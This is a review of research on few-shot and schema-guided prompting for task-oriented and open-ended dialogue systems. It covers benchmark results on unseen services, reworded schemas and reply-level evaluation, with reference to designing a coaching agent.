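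Small models also have trouble when the examples are too uniform. In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026), 16 examples were enough to get a model to answer in the required format, a single lowercase word. But when all 16 came from one question template, accuracy fell from 7.35% with no examples to 3.75%, because the model applied that template's shortcut to questions with the opposite logic. In another test, every example contained enough information for an answer, but the test questions did not. The model answered confidently anyway and was right 0.21% of the time. A coaching prompt in which every example has a neat reply could have a similar effect, since no example shows a coach saying she hasn't understood.

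### Number, order and form

There is no standard number of examples. Min and colleagues found little improvement beyond eight, but they tested classification and multiple-choice tasks, and a coach has many more situations to cover. PolyAI, a company that makes customer-service agents, recommends two or three for each step of a conversation: a clean case, a tricky one and one in which the agent has to ask for clarification. This seems sensible, but all three examples in the coaching prompt above are clean cases.

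Order also matters, but its effect varies by model. PolyAI puts examples immediately before the reply because it considers that position highly influential. Qiu and colleagues tested positions by editing 24 of their 32 film reviews. Llama-2-7B did worse with the edited reviews at the end (77.6%) than at the start (81.1%). They concluded that smaller models are especially sensitive to recent examples, but in their own tests Llama-3.1-8B did better with the edited reviews at the end (97.1%) than at the start (83.4%). A designer would have to try several orders on the model they plan to use.

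An example can be a single exchange or a whole conversation. Only a whole conversation can show a change of course, such as the point where a coach stops exploring and starts to plan. But it takes up far more of the prompt, and models don't necessarily learn the judgement behind it. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller in a 36-turn recording of a real flight. In half the runs, the prompt also contained a transcript of up to 49 turns from a different flight.

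The transcript made the models sound more like controllers. Word overlap with the real controller rose for eight of the nine models, by an average of 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when GPT-5.5 rated a sample of the replies from 1 to 5 for overall quality, the transcript added only 0.036, which could easily be chance (p = 0.55). Across all conditions, the replies scored about 4.1 for brevity and for handling aircraft call signs, and about 2.1 for giving the right instruction. This is a hard test of prompting with an example, because the right instruction often depends on traffic and weather that the model couldn't see, while a coach can find more of what it needs in the conversation.

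The same experiment shows that an agent's own earlier replies can work like examples. Under the most heavily scripted prompt, which had extra worked exchanges and many prohibitions, models began to answer "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction. Each "Roger" entered the conversation history and made the next more likely. Average word overlap rose from 0.159 to 0.224 when the researchers replaced the model's past replies with the real controller's. A coach that has asked six questions in a row may ask a seventh, whatever examples are at the top of the prompt.

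The designer can also attach a strategy label, such as "reflection", to each example reply. If the label comes before the reply, the model writes a label, *a*, first and then a reply to match:

*P(a, r | E, c) = P(a | E, c) × P(r | a, E, c)*

This separates choosing an action from wording the reply. Software can inspect the label and, for example, replace "advice" with "reflection" before the model writes the reply. The designer can also choose the label directly, much as users of Madotto, Lin and colleagues' *Few-Shot Bot* (2021) could pick a style such as "kind" or "anxious". The label makes a matching reply more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

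### Retrieving examples for each turn

A system can also search a large collection for the examples that best fit the current turn, instead of using the same ones every time. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) did this for booking conversations in *In-Context Learning for Few-Shot Dialogue State Tracking*. Their system, IC-DST, used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, to update the dialogue state.

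The prompt starts with the schema, laid out as one database table per domain with a column for each slot and three rows of sample values. Ten turns retrieved from annotated conversations follow. Each includes the dialogue state before the turn, the last remark from each side and the correct change to the state, written as a database query. The live turn comes last, without its query. If a user who had asked for Catalan food now wants French, the model should write a query that changes the food to French and leaves everything else unchanged.

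The simplest way to find similar turns is to convert each one into a vector with a small language model and take the nearest. However, turns that look alike may require different updates. Hu and colleagues therefore trained the retriever to put two turns close together if their state changes, *a* and *b*, are similar:

*s(a, b) = ½ (F_slot + F_slot-value)*

*F_slot* measures how much the two changes overlap in their slots, and *F_slot-value* measures how much they overlap in both slots and values. Both run from 0 to 1. A request for French food and a request for Catalan food share a slot but not a value, so their average score is ½ (1 + 0) = 0.5. A request for French food and a request for a taxi score 0.

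Hu and colleagues compared ways of choosing examples on 100 conversations, with 5% of the training data as the collection.

| Selection method | Joint goal accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 29.8% |
| Similar text | 49.2% |
| Retriever trained on state changes | 58.7% |
| Best match, given the correct answer | 82.9% |

The last method can't be used in practice because it needs the answer in advance, but it shows how much the results depend on the choice of examples. Codex was also doing more than copying, since repeating the answer from the nearest example that the trained retriever found scored only 16.3%.

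Accuracy also depends on what each example contains. It was 58.7% when examples contained the previous dialogue state and the latest turn, compared with 52.0% when they contained the entire conversation, partly because whole conversations sometimes exceeded Codex's input limit and had to be truncated. *Improving Dialogue State Tracking through Combinatorial Search for In-Context Examples* (2025) describes the trained retriever as the conventional approach.

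Some of the model's errors seem to come from following its examples too closely. In one case, a user chose a punting company in Cambridge and also asked for a cheap place to stay. The most similar example involved only choosing a punting company, and the model recorded the company but missed the hotel. In another, an annotator had forgotten to record that Churchill College is a college, and the model made the same omission for Queens' College. Wrong answers in the examples probably do more harm here than in Min's experiments because the model uses those answers to decide which slots to fill.

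A coach could retrieve examples too, but it is less clear what should count as similar. Matching the text would find other people with heavy workloads. When the woman says she supposes she could speak to her manager on Monday, a more useful example might involve someone who half-heartedly agrees to see a doctor. IC-DST could learn similarity of this kind because every turn in its collection was labeled with the correct state change. A coach's designer would need comparable labels, perhaps for strategies, and experts would often disagree about them.

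### Whether current models still need examples

Few-shot prompting began with models trained only to continue text, and examples could make such a model behave like an assistant. Current models are extensively trained to follow instructions, and many also reason before they answer. Examples now add little for some tasks.

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether including worked solutions in the prompt helps models solve two sets of maths problems. The solutions at first appeared to help with the easier set. But the standard scoring script took the last number in the output as the answer, while the prompt told the models to put their answer in a box. Models that had seen examples were more likely to end with the answer, so the script scored them more accurately. When the researchers scored the number in the box instead, the models did best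 with no examples.

They then tried seven ways of selecting examples, different numbers of examples, and solutions written by stronger models. Examples rarely helped the Qwen2.5 models, and the gains were small. Scrambling the examples or replacing half their text with "XXX" made little difference in most settings, which suggests that the models largely ignored them. The older Llama-2-7B still improved significantly with examples.

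Examples help more when the instruction doesn't convey the task, or when the model lacks specialist knowledge. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) uses an unfamiliar puzzle in which fruit names stand for points on a graph and the model must name the fruit two steps to the right. The instruction is only to complete a pattern. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6.1-Terra got over 80% right after 32 examples. In *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025), 16 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of materials-science questions from 52.17% to 73.52%, although other models got no such benefit.

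The effect of examples differs between models, even on one kind of task. Qiu and colleagues also gave models eight worked logic problems. On hard problems, Qwen3.5-27B rose from 82.0% without examples to 87.1% with them, while Gemma-4-31B fell from 87.3% to 85.9%. The much smaller Gemma-4-4B rose from 65.5% to 85.2% on medium problems. *TransMode-LLM* (2026), which has models predict how people travel, reports that examples helped in most cases and suggests that capable reasoning models may do best without them. However, its comparison favours examples because it compares the best result from several prompts with one to ten examples against a single result with none.

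Instruction training doesn't make a model worse at using examples. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) compared raw and instruction-trained versions of three model families on detecting illicit promotions, giving each version 32 retrieved examples. The instruction-trained versions did better in every family.

Developers give mixed advice on using examples. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers its latest models, calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure, and recommends varying them so that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns. An earlier Anthropic page asked for three to five examples and added "More examples = better performance", but the current advice is "a few well-crafted examples". OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for the superseded o3 and o4-mini, recommends trying a prompt without examples first and warns that examples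 that don't quite match the instructions can produce poor results.

Google's *Prompt design strategies* takes the opposite view. It recommends always including examples, and even dropping the instructions if the examples are clear enough, but warns that too many examples can make the model follow them too closely. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* says that examples must be accompanied by clear instructions. None of these guides gives experimental results, but their emphasis on format and tone agrees with the experiments. Tone is a large part of a coach's job, so examples may be more useful for coaching than for maths.

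### Compared with instructions and fine-tuning

Designers often put examples in the system prompt alongside instructions, so they rarely have to choose between the two. Instructions are better for conditional rules. A designer can write "If the person asks for advice, offer two options and ask what she thinks of them" in one sentence, but a model would need several examples to infer the same rule. Examples are better for qualities that are hard to describe, such as how tentative a reflection should sound. Edits to either take effect immediately.

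Examples usually take up more of the input. By Google's rule of thumb, 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 words, so the three coaching examples come to fewer than 200 tokens. An hour-long coaching session of 8,000 words would take 10,000 to 13,000 tokens, and five such sessions would take at least 50,000. The model has to process all of these tokens again at every turn.

Developers can reduce this cost by caching, which stores the processed form of a prompt's opening for reuse. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input rate to write to the cache, so caching saves money only if later turns reuse the text. Caching therefore suits fixed examples, but it saves much less with retrieved examples because they change from turn to turn.

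Fine-tuning requires training up front, but afterwards the prompt can be short. Changing the method means more training, whereas with IC-DST a developer can correct a mistake by adding or removing an example. OpenAI has advised developers to start with no examples, then add some, and fine-tune only if neither works.

The amount of data also matters. Hu and colleagues tested IC-DST on a standard booking dataset. With 1% of the training conversations (about 80), it reached 43.1% joint goal accuracy, against 33.8% for the best fine-tuned system. With all the training data, it reached 50.7%, against 56.7% for the best fine-tuned system. These are 2022 models, and the gap may be different now. But a counselling service with a dozen good transcripts is much closer to the 1% case, and privacy rules may keep it from collecting many more.

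## Benchmark tests on services and tasks a system has not seen

Schema-guided dialogue is meant to let a system handle a new service from its description alone. The Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset tests this with 4,201 conversations covering 21 services, 15 of which are unseen, meaning they do not appear in the training data. *More Robust Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking via Tree-Based Paraphrase Ranking* (Coca, Tseng and colleagues, 2023) reports that 77% of these conversations involve at least one unseen service. At each user turn, a script compares the model's predicted dialogue state with the recorded correct one.

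### How strict the score is

The main score is joint goal accuracy, which counts a turn as correct only if every slot is right. If a state has *n* slots, and the model gets each one right with probability *p* independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct state is *pⁿ*. At 95% per slot, that chance is about 81% for four slots and about 60% for ten.

Real errors aren't independent, and they persist because the dialogue state carries over from turn to turn. If a model records the wrong city at the second of ten user turns and never corrects it, nine of the ten turns count as wrong. The first model for the dataset, by Rastogi and colleagues, got 56.0% of slot values right on average, but only 25.4% of turns. For rental cars, it got 48.0% of slot values and 8.6% of turns right.

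The score is lenient in other ways. A value for a free slot can earn partial credit if it nearly matches the recorded one. A model also gets credit for recording nothing when there is nothing to record, which can greatly inflate its score. On the alarm service, the same model got only 1.8% of slot values right but had a joint goal accuracy of 57.7%, presumably because many turns in those conversations contained no values.

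### Scores on unseen services

*The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019) included a competition on this dataset, and accuracy rose quickly. The winning system, paDST, was right on 84.6% of turns with unseen services, compared with 20.0% for the first model. It used hand-written rules and extra training data made by translating text into Chinese and back, among other aids that a general method would lack.

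Much of the early progress seems to have come from letting the model read each description together with the conversation, as Ruan and colleagues did. In *SGD-QA*, Zhang, Noroozi and colleagues (2021) compared such a model with the original one. On single-domain conversations from the development set (data for checking a model before the final test), it scored 58.8% on unseen services, compared with 32.4% for the original.

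Later systems, such as D3ST by Zhao and colleagues, did not use paDST's special rules. *Span-Selective Linear Attention Transformers for Effective and Robust Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking* (Bebensee and Lee, 2023) introduced SPLAT, which can select only values that already appear in its input.

| System | Weights | Seen services | Unseen services | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model (2019) | 110 million | 41.2% | 20.0% | 25.4% |
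| paDST (2019) | 340 million | 92.4% | 84.6% | 86.5% |
| D3ST, smallest (2022) | 220 million | 92.5% | 66.4% | 72.9% |
| D3ST, largest (2022) | 11 billion | 95.8% | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| SPLAT, smaller (2023) | 110 million | 94.5% | 75.2% | 80.1% |
| SPLAT, larger (2023) | 340 million | 94.6% | 82.2% | 85.3% |

Model size mattered much more for unseen services than for seen ones. Going from the smallest D3ST to the largest added 3.3 percentage points on seen services and 16.9 on unseen ones. A small model can learn the services it trains on almost as well as a large model can, but it is worse at working out an unfamiliar service from a description.

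Even the largest model in the table is much smaller than GPT-3 was in 2020, so these scores don't show how well a current language model would do. The experiments that changed the schemas are more useful today because they show what the scores depended on.

### Rewording the schemas

A small group of people wrote all 45 schemas in a very uniform style. For instance, every description of a yes-or-no slot started with "Boolean flag" or "Whether". Lee, Gupta and colleagues (2021) suspected in *SGD-X* that models had learned this style and that developers who wrote differently would get worse results.

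The researchers paid more than 400 online crowd workers to reword the schemas. Some workers saw only a slot's description and wrote a name for it, while others saw only the name and wrote a description, so that they couldn't copy the original wording. The researchers checked the results and assembled five new versions of each schema, ordered from the closest to the original wording to the most distant. The conversations and correct answers stayed the same.

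Two leading models did clearly worse on the five rewordings. Ruan's system fell from 60.5% on the original schemas to an average of 49.9%, and T5DST fell from 72.6% to 64.0%. (Ruan and colleagues had reported 72.2% for their system, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce this.) Ruan's system lost most on the services it had trained on, where it fell from 80.1% to 60.7%. It had apparently learned to recognise those services' descriptions without learning much about what they meant.

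Lee and colleagues also measured how much a model's answers vary with the wording. For each turn *t*, they scored the model on all five versions and divided the standard deviation of the scores, *sₜ*, by their mean, *mₜ*. Schema sensitivity is the average of this ratio over all *T* turns:

*SS = (1/T) Σₜ sₜ / mₜ*

A turn that the model gets right under all five schema wordings contributes 0 to the sensitivity score, while one it gets right under only three contributes about 0.91. Ruan's system had a sensitivity of 0.52 and T5DST had 0.40, so whether these models got a turn right often depended on how the schema was worded.

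The size of the drop is uncertain. When Coca and colleagues trained their own version of T5DST, it scored similarly on the original schemas (70.0%) but averaged only 50.4% on the reworded ones. Differences in training that hardly affect the standard test can evidently have a large effect on results with reworded schemas.

Larger models have the same problem. The largest D3ST scored about 85% on the two closest rewordings but 68.9% on the most distant, slightly below the version with 770 million weights (69.1%). SPLAT was less affected by the rewording.

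| System | Original schemas | Average of five rewordings | Lowest of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3ST, 770 million weights | 80.0% | 75.3% | 69.1% |
| D3ST, 11 billion | 86.4% | 77.8% | 68.9% |
| SPLAT, 110 million | 80.1% | 76.0% | 72.3% |
| SPLAT, 340 million | 85.3% | 82.8% | 80.0% |

When the schema descriptions were worded least like the originals, the smaller version of SPLAT beat a version of D3ST a hundred times its size, although D3ST still had the better average. Bebensee and Lee attribute SPLAT's result to the restriction on its output. A model that can only choose from its input text can make fewer kinds of mistakes when a description confuses it. But this restriction would be a handicap in counselling when people don't name what they feel.

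### How much the descriptions contribute

Zhao and colleagues tested the value of descriptions by training D3ST with short element names such as "music_2-genre" instead, and then with the letters of those names scrambled. On the original test, the largest version scored 86.4% with full descriptions, 79.7% with the short names, and 64.8% with the scrambled names.

The last figure is surprisingly high. Seen services make up about a quarter of the score, so even if the model had been perfect on those, it must have got about 53% of turns right on unseen services with meaningless descriptions. The researchers left the values of closed slots readable, which made a slot with the options "bedroom speaker", "kitchen speaker" and "tv" easy to identify whatever its description was. Some turns probably also had so little to record that the conversation alone was enough. A good part of the accuracy on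 unseen services therefore doesn't show that the model understood the schema's descriptions.

Rewording also removed much of the benefit of a good description. On the five SGD-X versions, D3ST averaged 77.8% with full descriptions and 67.1% with scrambled names. The advantage of full descriptions fell from 21.6 points to 10.7, so about half of it seems to have depended on familiar phrasing.

T5DST handles reworded schemas better when its training data is more varied. Lee and colleagues translated the training schemas into other languages and back, and training on the resulting phrasings raised the model's average on the reworded schemas from 64.0% to 70.8%. Training on the crowd workers' own rewordings raised it to 73.3%.

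Coca, Tseng and colleagues (2023) got a larger improvement in a second paper, *Grounding Description-Driven Dialogue State Trackers with Knowledge-Seeking Turns*, by adding a bit of conversation to each description. For example, they paired "name of the city" with a question that a system had asked to get this information, "In which location should I check?" With these questions, the smallest D3ST went from 56.5% to 69.5% on the reworded schemas, about the same as when it trained on the human rewordings (69.7%). One student collected all the questions in a day. The model also needed questions for the unseen services, so a developer would have to supply a few along with the schema. This mixes the two methods, since the questions are small examples of how people talk about a slot.

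### One example in place of the descriptions

In *Show, Don't Tell*, Gupta, Lee and colleagues (2022) replaced the descriptions with an example. For a payment service, D3ST's input would describe one slot as the amount of money to send and another as the account to send it to. Gupta and colleagues instead gave the model a short conversation in which a user pays Jerry $82 by credit card and asks to keep the transaction private, followed by the correct value of each slot. For each service, they wrote one conversation that used every slot.

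The example worked slightly better than descriptions. On unseen services, the largest model reached 86.4%, compared with 83.3% for D3ST and 85.2% for a model that read one description at a time. The advantage was bigger with only ten training conversations per service, where the model scored 70.7% over the whole test set against D3ST's 51.0%. It also did better on the reworded schemas, at 81.2% against 77.8%, although only the slot names in its input changed.

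Some individual errors show how an example can help or mislead a model. One user asks for tickets to Anaheim and then says he is "traveling to Sacramento on the 4th". The recorded answer lists Sacramento as his departure city. D3ST swapped the two cities, while the model given an example got them right. But when another user wanted to see a Broadway show, the model given an example recorded the event type as "music" instead of "theater", because the event in its example was a concert.

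The two methods took similar effort. An experienced annotator needed about two hours to write examples for all 45 services and an hour and a half to write descriptions. Giving the model up to five examples per service did not improve its results, and neither did combining an example with the descriptions. Coca's results suggest that combining the two can still help a smaller model when the wording is unfamiliar.

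This is weaker evidence for few-shot prompting than it looks, because Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their model on thousands of conversations, each with an example in the same format. The model was therefore trained to use such examples. The input also included the slot names, which carry much of the meaning of a description. The experiment compares two ways of writing a schema for a fine-tuned model, and doesn't test whether a model without that fine-tuning could do the task from examples alone.

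### Schema prompts against few-shot prompts

Zhang and colleagues compared schema-guided and few-shot prompting without any training, and the schema-guided version performed much better. For the few-shot version, they replaced the slot list and policy of their system, SGP-TOD, with turns chosen at random from the training conversations. They tried different numbers of turns and kept the best, which was 15 for MultiWOZ, a dataset of conversations about seven kinds of service in Cambridge, and 10 for RADDLE, a set of smaller tests drawn from it.

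The models had to produce complete replies here, so joint goal accuracy was no longer enough. The main measure, Success, is the share of conversations in which the system gives the user all the information requested, such as a phone number or postcode. Both versions in this table used ChatGPT.

| Test | Few-shot prompt | Schema prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ 2.2, all domains | 24.5% | 54.7% |
| RADDLE, attractions | 67.0% | 94.0% |
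| RADDLE, trains | 65.7% | 74.2% |
| RADDLE, hotels | 26.5% | 57.0% |
| RADDLE, restaurants | 55.5% | 82.5% |

With GPT-3.5 in place of ChatGPT, the schema prompt scored 72.5% on MultiWOZ, not far below the 78.0% of the best system trained on more than 8,000 conversations. The schema also made the agent easier to extend. With its four extra turns for signature dishes and deliveries, the restaurant agent scored 86% on Success, compared with 54% for a few-shot prompt with turns from ten conversations about the new functions.

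Zhang and colleagues write that SGP-TOD beat few-shot prompting on every RADDLE measure, but their results for ChatGPT contradict this. In all five tests above, the few-shot replies overlapped more with the wording of the human replies, though only by about a point. Zhang and colleagues attribute SGP-TOD's low overlap to the lack of variety in its sample turns.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

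The experiments tested different skills. Gupta's model only had to track the dialogue state, which requires matching people's words to slots. One conversation that uses every slot contains nearly all the information needed for that. Writing whole replies also requires handling situations such as nine matching hotels, no matches, or a user who hasn't said which day, and fifteen random turns will miss many of these.

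The quality of the examples differed too. Gupta and colleagues wrote theirs to cover the whole schema, while Zhang and colleagues chose theirs at random. Random selection is a weak form of few-shot prompting. In Hu and colleagues' state-tracking experiments, it did about half as well as a trained retriever. Better selection might not have closed the gap here, though. Zhang and colleagues also report results for another ChatGPT system, which used slot descriptions and retrieved four examples for the task at hand. Its Success score was 20%, up from 15% without them.

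SGP-TOD's policy is written as sample turns, so the comparison with few-shot prompting was partly between designed examples and undesigned ones. The slot list also accounts for some of the difference. Removing the part of the prompt that contained it lowered GPT-3.5's Success score by nearly 17 points, and removing the policy lowered it by about 15. A fairer comparison would give the few-shot prompt the same slot list and let a designer choose the turns, but the two prompts would then be almost the same.

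The practical lesson for someone designing a coaching agent seems to be that having to write out a policy makes them more likely to notice a situation it doesn't cover.

### New tasks with a different order of steps

The third dataset in Zhang's study was *STAR* (2020), on which Mehri and Eskenazi had tested their schema graphs. The model must choose the system's next action in a task it hasn't trained on. The tests included no few-shot method for comparison, so the results cover only ways of using a schema.

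| System | New task | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier graph, mostly system actions | 24.9% | 28.6% |
| Mehri and Eskenazi's graph, with user remarks | 51.3% | 57.9% |
| SGP-TOD with Codex, no training | 51.0% | 53.7% |

Adding the user's remarks to the graph roughly doubled the accuracy. SGP-TOD came close to that higher accuracy with only two sample turns from other tasks, while the two graph models had trained on about 2,500 conversations. Using ten sample turns instead of two made almost no difference, so the policy itself seems to account for most of SGP-TOD's accuracy.

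The best systems chose the wrong action in more than 40% of turns, even though they were given a written policy and the users cooperated throughout. Mehri and Eskenazi suggest adding several phrasings of each user remark to the schema graph, though this would take more manual work. Surprisingly, holding out a whole domain led to higher scores than holding out one task, possibly because a model trained on restaurant searches follows the same steps when making a reservation.

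### How new the unseen services are

Four of the 15 unseen services in the Schema-Guided Dialogue test set belong to domains missing from the training data: alarms, messaging, payments and trains. The other 11 are new services in familiar domains, such as a second restaurant service. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of the intent names and 65% of the slot names in the unseen schemas appear verbatim in the training schemas. In their reworded versions of the schemas, these shares fall to 2% and 8%.

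The conversations are also alike in structure, because they all come from one simulator. Two programs, one playing the user and the other the system, exchanged actions such as "request location" or "offer restaurant" until they had completed a list of intents. Templates turned each action into a plain sentence, and a crowd worker then rewrote the whole conversation to sound natural, repeating the slot values exactly. Rastogi and colleagues note that the simulator has no rules for particular domains, which made it easy to apply to new services. But it also means that a conversation with an unseen payment service develops in much the same way as thousands of training conversations about hotels and films. And because one person rewrote both sides, the conversations contain no real misunderstandings.

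Rastogi and colleagues anticipate the objection that simulated conversations aren't natural and don't cover enough. They reply that simulation is cheap, can produce a wide range of conversations and gives nearly error-free labels, whereas 40% of turns in the first version of MultiWOZ, where people typed both sides of the conversation, had annotation errors. They also modelled the simulator on conversations in earlier datasets. These are good reasons to build a training set this way, but the objection still applies to the test, since a model could learn patterns specific to the simulator and benefit from them on every unseen service.

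A better check is to train on one dataset and test on another. Zhao and colleagues did this with the largest D3ST, and accuracy fell sharply. On MultiWOZ, it scored 28.9% after training on the simulated conversations, compared with 75.9% after training on MultiWOZ itself. On the simulated conversations, it scored 23.1% after training on MultiWOZ, compared with 86.4% after training on the simulated conversations. The subjects were largely familiar, since both datasets include restaurants, hotels and trains. Zhao and colleagues attribute the errors to differences in how the two schemas organize information, and to knowledge that a schema doesn't contain. Some errors may only reflect different conventions, because MultiWOZ requires an exact match. But a developer's new service will have its own conventions too, so the results on unseen services probably overstate how well D3ST would have worked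 there.

Zhao and colleagues also tested D3ST on conversations they wrote for more unusual services, including one that submits papers to a conference. D3ST recorded the conference, title, first author and email address correctly. They report that D3ST did surprisingly well on all of these conversations, although there were only a handful and they wrote the schemas too.

Submitting a paper still involves filling in a form. Nearly all of these tests cover the shortest of the three distances, a new service of a familiar kind, and STAR also covers new tasks. None of them includes a conversation where people could reasonably disagree about what to record, as they often could in coaching.

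## Reply-by-reply tests on open-ended conversation

A conversation about loneliness has no single correct next reply, but a recording of one shows what a human helper said. In some tests, researchers therefore stop a recorded conversation just before one of the helper's turns and have the model write that turn. In others, they give the model a single request with no earlier conversation. Both kinds of test end after one reply, so they don't show how the person would have responded to it.

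### Ways to score one reply

The cheapest method is to count the words that the model's reply shares with the human's. One common score, F1, combines precision *P*, the share of the model's words that also appear in the human reply, with recall *R*, the share of the human's words that appear in the model's:

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

Suppose a human coach told the woman who sits in her car for ten minutes before work, "You have to talk yourself into going in." A model that writes "You have to talk yourself into a holiday" shares six of the eight words and scores 0.75. "What is it about the building that stops you?" is a good reply, but it shares only "you" and scores 0.12. An average over thousands of replies gives some idea of whether a model sounds like the people in the dataset, but it is a poor guide to whether any one reply was good. BLEU and ROUGE, which compare sequences of words, have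 the same weakness.

Researchers can also train a classifier to label replies as, say, empathetic or persuasive, or ask people to rate them, as was done for the virtual cancer patient. Raters can accept any good reply, but they judge it from a transcript of a conversation about someone else's problem.

Whatever the scoring method, the model gets help from a conversation history in which a human has already asked sensible questions and set the tone. In Ghazanfari and colleagues' air traffic test, such a history made the models sound more like the real controller. Researchers have since measured how models' emotional support changes without one.

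### Few-Shot Bot

The first broad test of few-shot prompting on conversation dates from 2021 and is now mainly of historical interest. Madotto and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights that was trained only to continue text. It could process about 2,000 tokens, so a prompt could hold one to 17 examples, depending on their length. They used it to write replies for nine datasets and compared its results with those of systems trained on the full data. The table gives F1, multiplied by 100, for six of the nine datasets.

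| Conversation | Examples in prompt | Few-Shot Bot | Best trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk between invented personas | 6 | 18.7 | 21.7 |
| Emotional experiences | 17 | 18.1 | 19.6 |
| Everyday chat | 6 | 16.9 | 18.2 |
| Chat about a photo | 10 | 12.2 | 13.1 |
| Chat using a Wikipedia sentence | 1 | 23.7 | 38.4 |
| Chat using web search results | 2 | 15.8 | 25.7 |

The other three datasets covered repeat conversations between the same people, discussions based on a database of facts, and an assistant for navigation, weather and calendars. The prompted model beat every trained system on weather questions, but not on navigation or calendar questions.

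In casual talk, the prompted model came within about three points of the best trained system. It fell 10 to 15 points behind when the reply had to use a fact from Wikipedia or the web, and more examples did not help. The small gaps in casual talk are hard to interpret because every system scored low, as expected when many different replies are acceptable. On ROUGE, the gap in persona small talk was much wider (24.5 against 33.7). Madotto and colleagues acknowledge that a good reply may share no words with the recorded one, and they had no budget for human raters.

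Their bot also had to decide which set of examples to use. It had one prompt per skill, and for each it computed how probable the current conversation *X* would be if it followed that skill's examples, *E_y*. It then chose the skill with the highest probability:

*y\* = argmax P(X | E_y), over all skills y*

With six examples per skill, prompt-based selection picked the right one of 16 skills 78% of the time, compared with 84% for a classifier fine-tuned on the same examples. A designer can add a skill by writing a new prompt, without retraining. The test counted a choice as right if it named the dataset that the conversation came from. It didn't cover messages that move from small talk to a bereavement in one sentence, which don't fit a single dataset.

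A safety classifier flagged 47% of the bot's replies to offensive remarks, compared with 25% for a leading trained chatbot. The bot's examples came from friendly conversations, which may have taught it to agree with users.

### The same examples in booking and in counselling

A later study tested the same models on both booking and open-ended conversation. Joshi, Priya and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Prompting for Conversational Tasks*, gave five models, most with about 7 billion weights, prompts with no examples, one or two. These are the ROUGE scores for Llama 2, on a scale from 0 to 1:

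| Conversation | No examples | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking and travel information | 0.086 | 0.320 | 0.273 |
| Bargaining over second-hand goods | 0.083 | 0.230 | 0.208 |
| Persuading someone to give to charity | 0.131 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| Counselling victims of crime | 0.087 | 0.088 | 0.090 |
| Talk about emotional experiences | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.068 |

One example more than doubled one model's score in booking and bargaining but barely changed it in counselling. Three of the other four models also improved sharply in booking and bargaining. This doesn't necessarily mean that examples steer bookings but not counselling.

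The human ratings contradict this. On a scale from 1 to 5, raters scored the empathy of Llama 2's counselling replies at 2.64 with no examples, 3.37 with one and 3.96 with two. The replies' scores for counselling strategy rose from 2.88 to 3.79. The examples evidently improved the replies without bringing their wording any closer to the recorded ones. Booking replies follow formulas, so an example is likely to contain phrases that the next reply will need, but two good counselling replies may share hardly any phrases. Joshi and colleagues give more weight to the ratings, because several replies can be valid. However, the benefit wasn't reliable. OPT, another model, improved slightly with one example, but its empathy score fell from 3.18 to 2.19 with the second.

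### Wording a strategy

A strategy label separates the choice of an action from its wording. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Generation through Prompting*, tested only the wording, using InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. They used conversations in which one person either supports another through a problem or tries to persuade them to donate to Save the Children. Annotators had already labelled each of the helper's or persuader's turns with a strategy.

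The prompt described the situation and then gave the conversation so far. Each of the helper's turns followed its plain-language label, such as "The Therapist acknowledges the Patient's feelings by paraphrasing their situation," and the last label came just before the reply the model had to write. The prompt included no other conversations as examples, so it was closer to schema-guided dialogue than to few-shot prompting, although the earlier labelled turns probably served as examples too.

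Crowd workers judged 100 replies from each dataset. In emotional support, 88% of the prompted replies matched the strategy label, compared with 81% for a fine-tuned model and 85% for the original human replies. In persuasion, the figures were 89%, 88% and 83%. The workers preferred the prompted reply to the human one in 64% of the emotional-support pairs. They preferred it to the fine-tuned model's reply in only 52%, which is odd because the fine-tuned model usually lost to the humans. With samples this small, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

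Beating the human replies is also a modest result, because crowd workers wrote many of them, and Chen and colleagues don't expect the model to do better than expert therapists. When they put their prompts into a working persuasion bot, the people who chatted with it found it more convincing than a fine-tuned version (4.29 against 3.77 out of 5). But the bot followed a fixed plan of strategies, and the reply tests used the strategies from the human conversations, so the model never had to decide when to use a strategy such as paraphrasing.

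### Choosing a strategy

In *Prompting and Evaluating Large Language Models for Proactive Dialogues*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2023) left the choice of action to the model and compared three prompts. The first only asked for a reply. The second listed the possible actions and asked the model to choose one before replying. The third also asked it to write out its reasoning before choosing.

In one test, a user asked an ambiguous question about a passage, and the model should have asked what the user meant. Raters scored how helpful ChatGPT's clarifying questions were:

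| Prompt | No examples | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Choose an action, then reply | 17.6 | 23.5 |
| Reason, choose an action, then reply | 32.4 | 45.9 |

An example helped only when the prompt also listed asking for clarification as an option, and that list is in effect a very small schema. The best fine-tuned system scored 56.0. On questions about finance it scored 80.1 and ChatGPT scored 35.8, so a good prompt did not make up for missing specialist knowledge.

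ChatGPT did worse at bargaining. Playing the seller of a second-hand item, it tended to accept an offer when it should have made another. Deng and colleagues measured how well it held out with the ratio

*(seller's current price − buyer's target) / (listed price − buyer's target)*

For an item listed at $100 with a buyer hoping to pay $60, the plain prompt's ratio of 0.48 means a price of about $79. Listing the strategies lowered this to $77, and adding reasoning raised it to about $82. When the researchers told ChatGPT which strategy the human seller had used, the price rose to about $86. ChatGPT could carry out a strategy much better than it could pick one, which supports separating the two steps, as Chen and colleagues had done.

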